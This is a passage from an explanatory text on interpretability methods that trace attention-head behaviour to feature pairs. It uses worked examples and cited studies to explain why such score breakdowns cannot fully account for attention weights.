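Replacing "yellow" with "red" changes $\alpha_{ij}$, but the method takes $\alpha_{ij}$ as given, so it cannot show that the colour word affects where the head attends. In both versions of the question, it traced influence to broadly similar features at "banana", which did not explain why the results differed. The two versions differed in which heads attended to "banana". Jermyn and colleagues likewise say that their own methods that reuse a model's attention patterns cannot explain, even in principle,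 how those patterns form.

Splitting up a score does not fully explain a weight either, because softmax computes each weight from all the scores in the row. Suppose one pair of features adds 5 points to every token's score, and another adds 2 points to the score of "banana" alone. The first pair contributes more to the score of "banana" but has no effect on the weights, while the second makes the weight on "banana" 7.39 times as large relative to every other token. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain how other tokens' scores affect a weight. It computes the contributions for every token, including negative ones, but an analyst has to search them by hand to learn why the head did not attend elsewhere. Comparing the contributions for two tokens in the same row helps, because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

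The explanation can also leave out the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there. They could not fully trace how the model had identified the correct answer, because their features missed much of the relevant information.

A list of feature pairs also describes only one text, so the lists that Luger and colleagues examined for the year-linking head did not reveal its cutoff. A simple way to test such an explanation without access to the features is to change the words that supply them, as Luger and colleagues did when they swapped Ivory Coast for Zambia.
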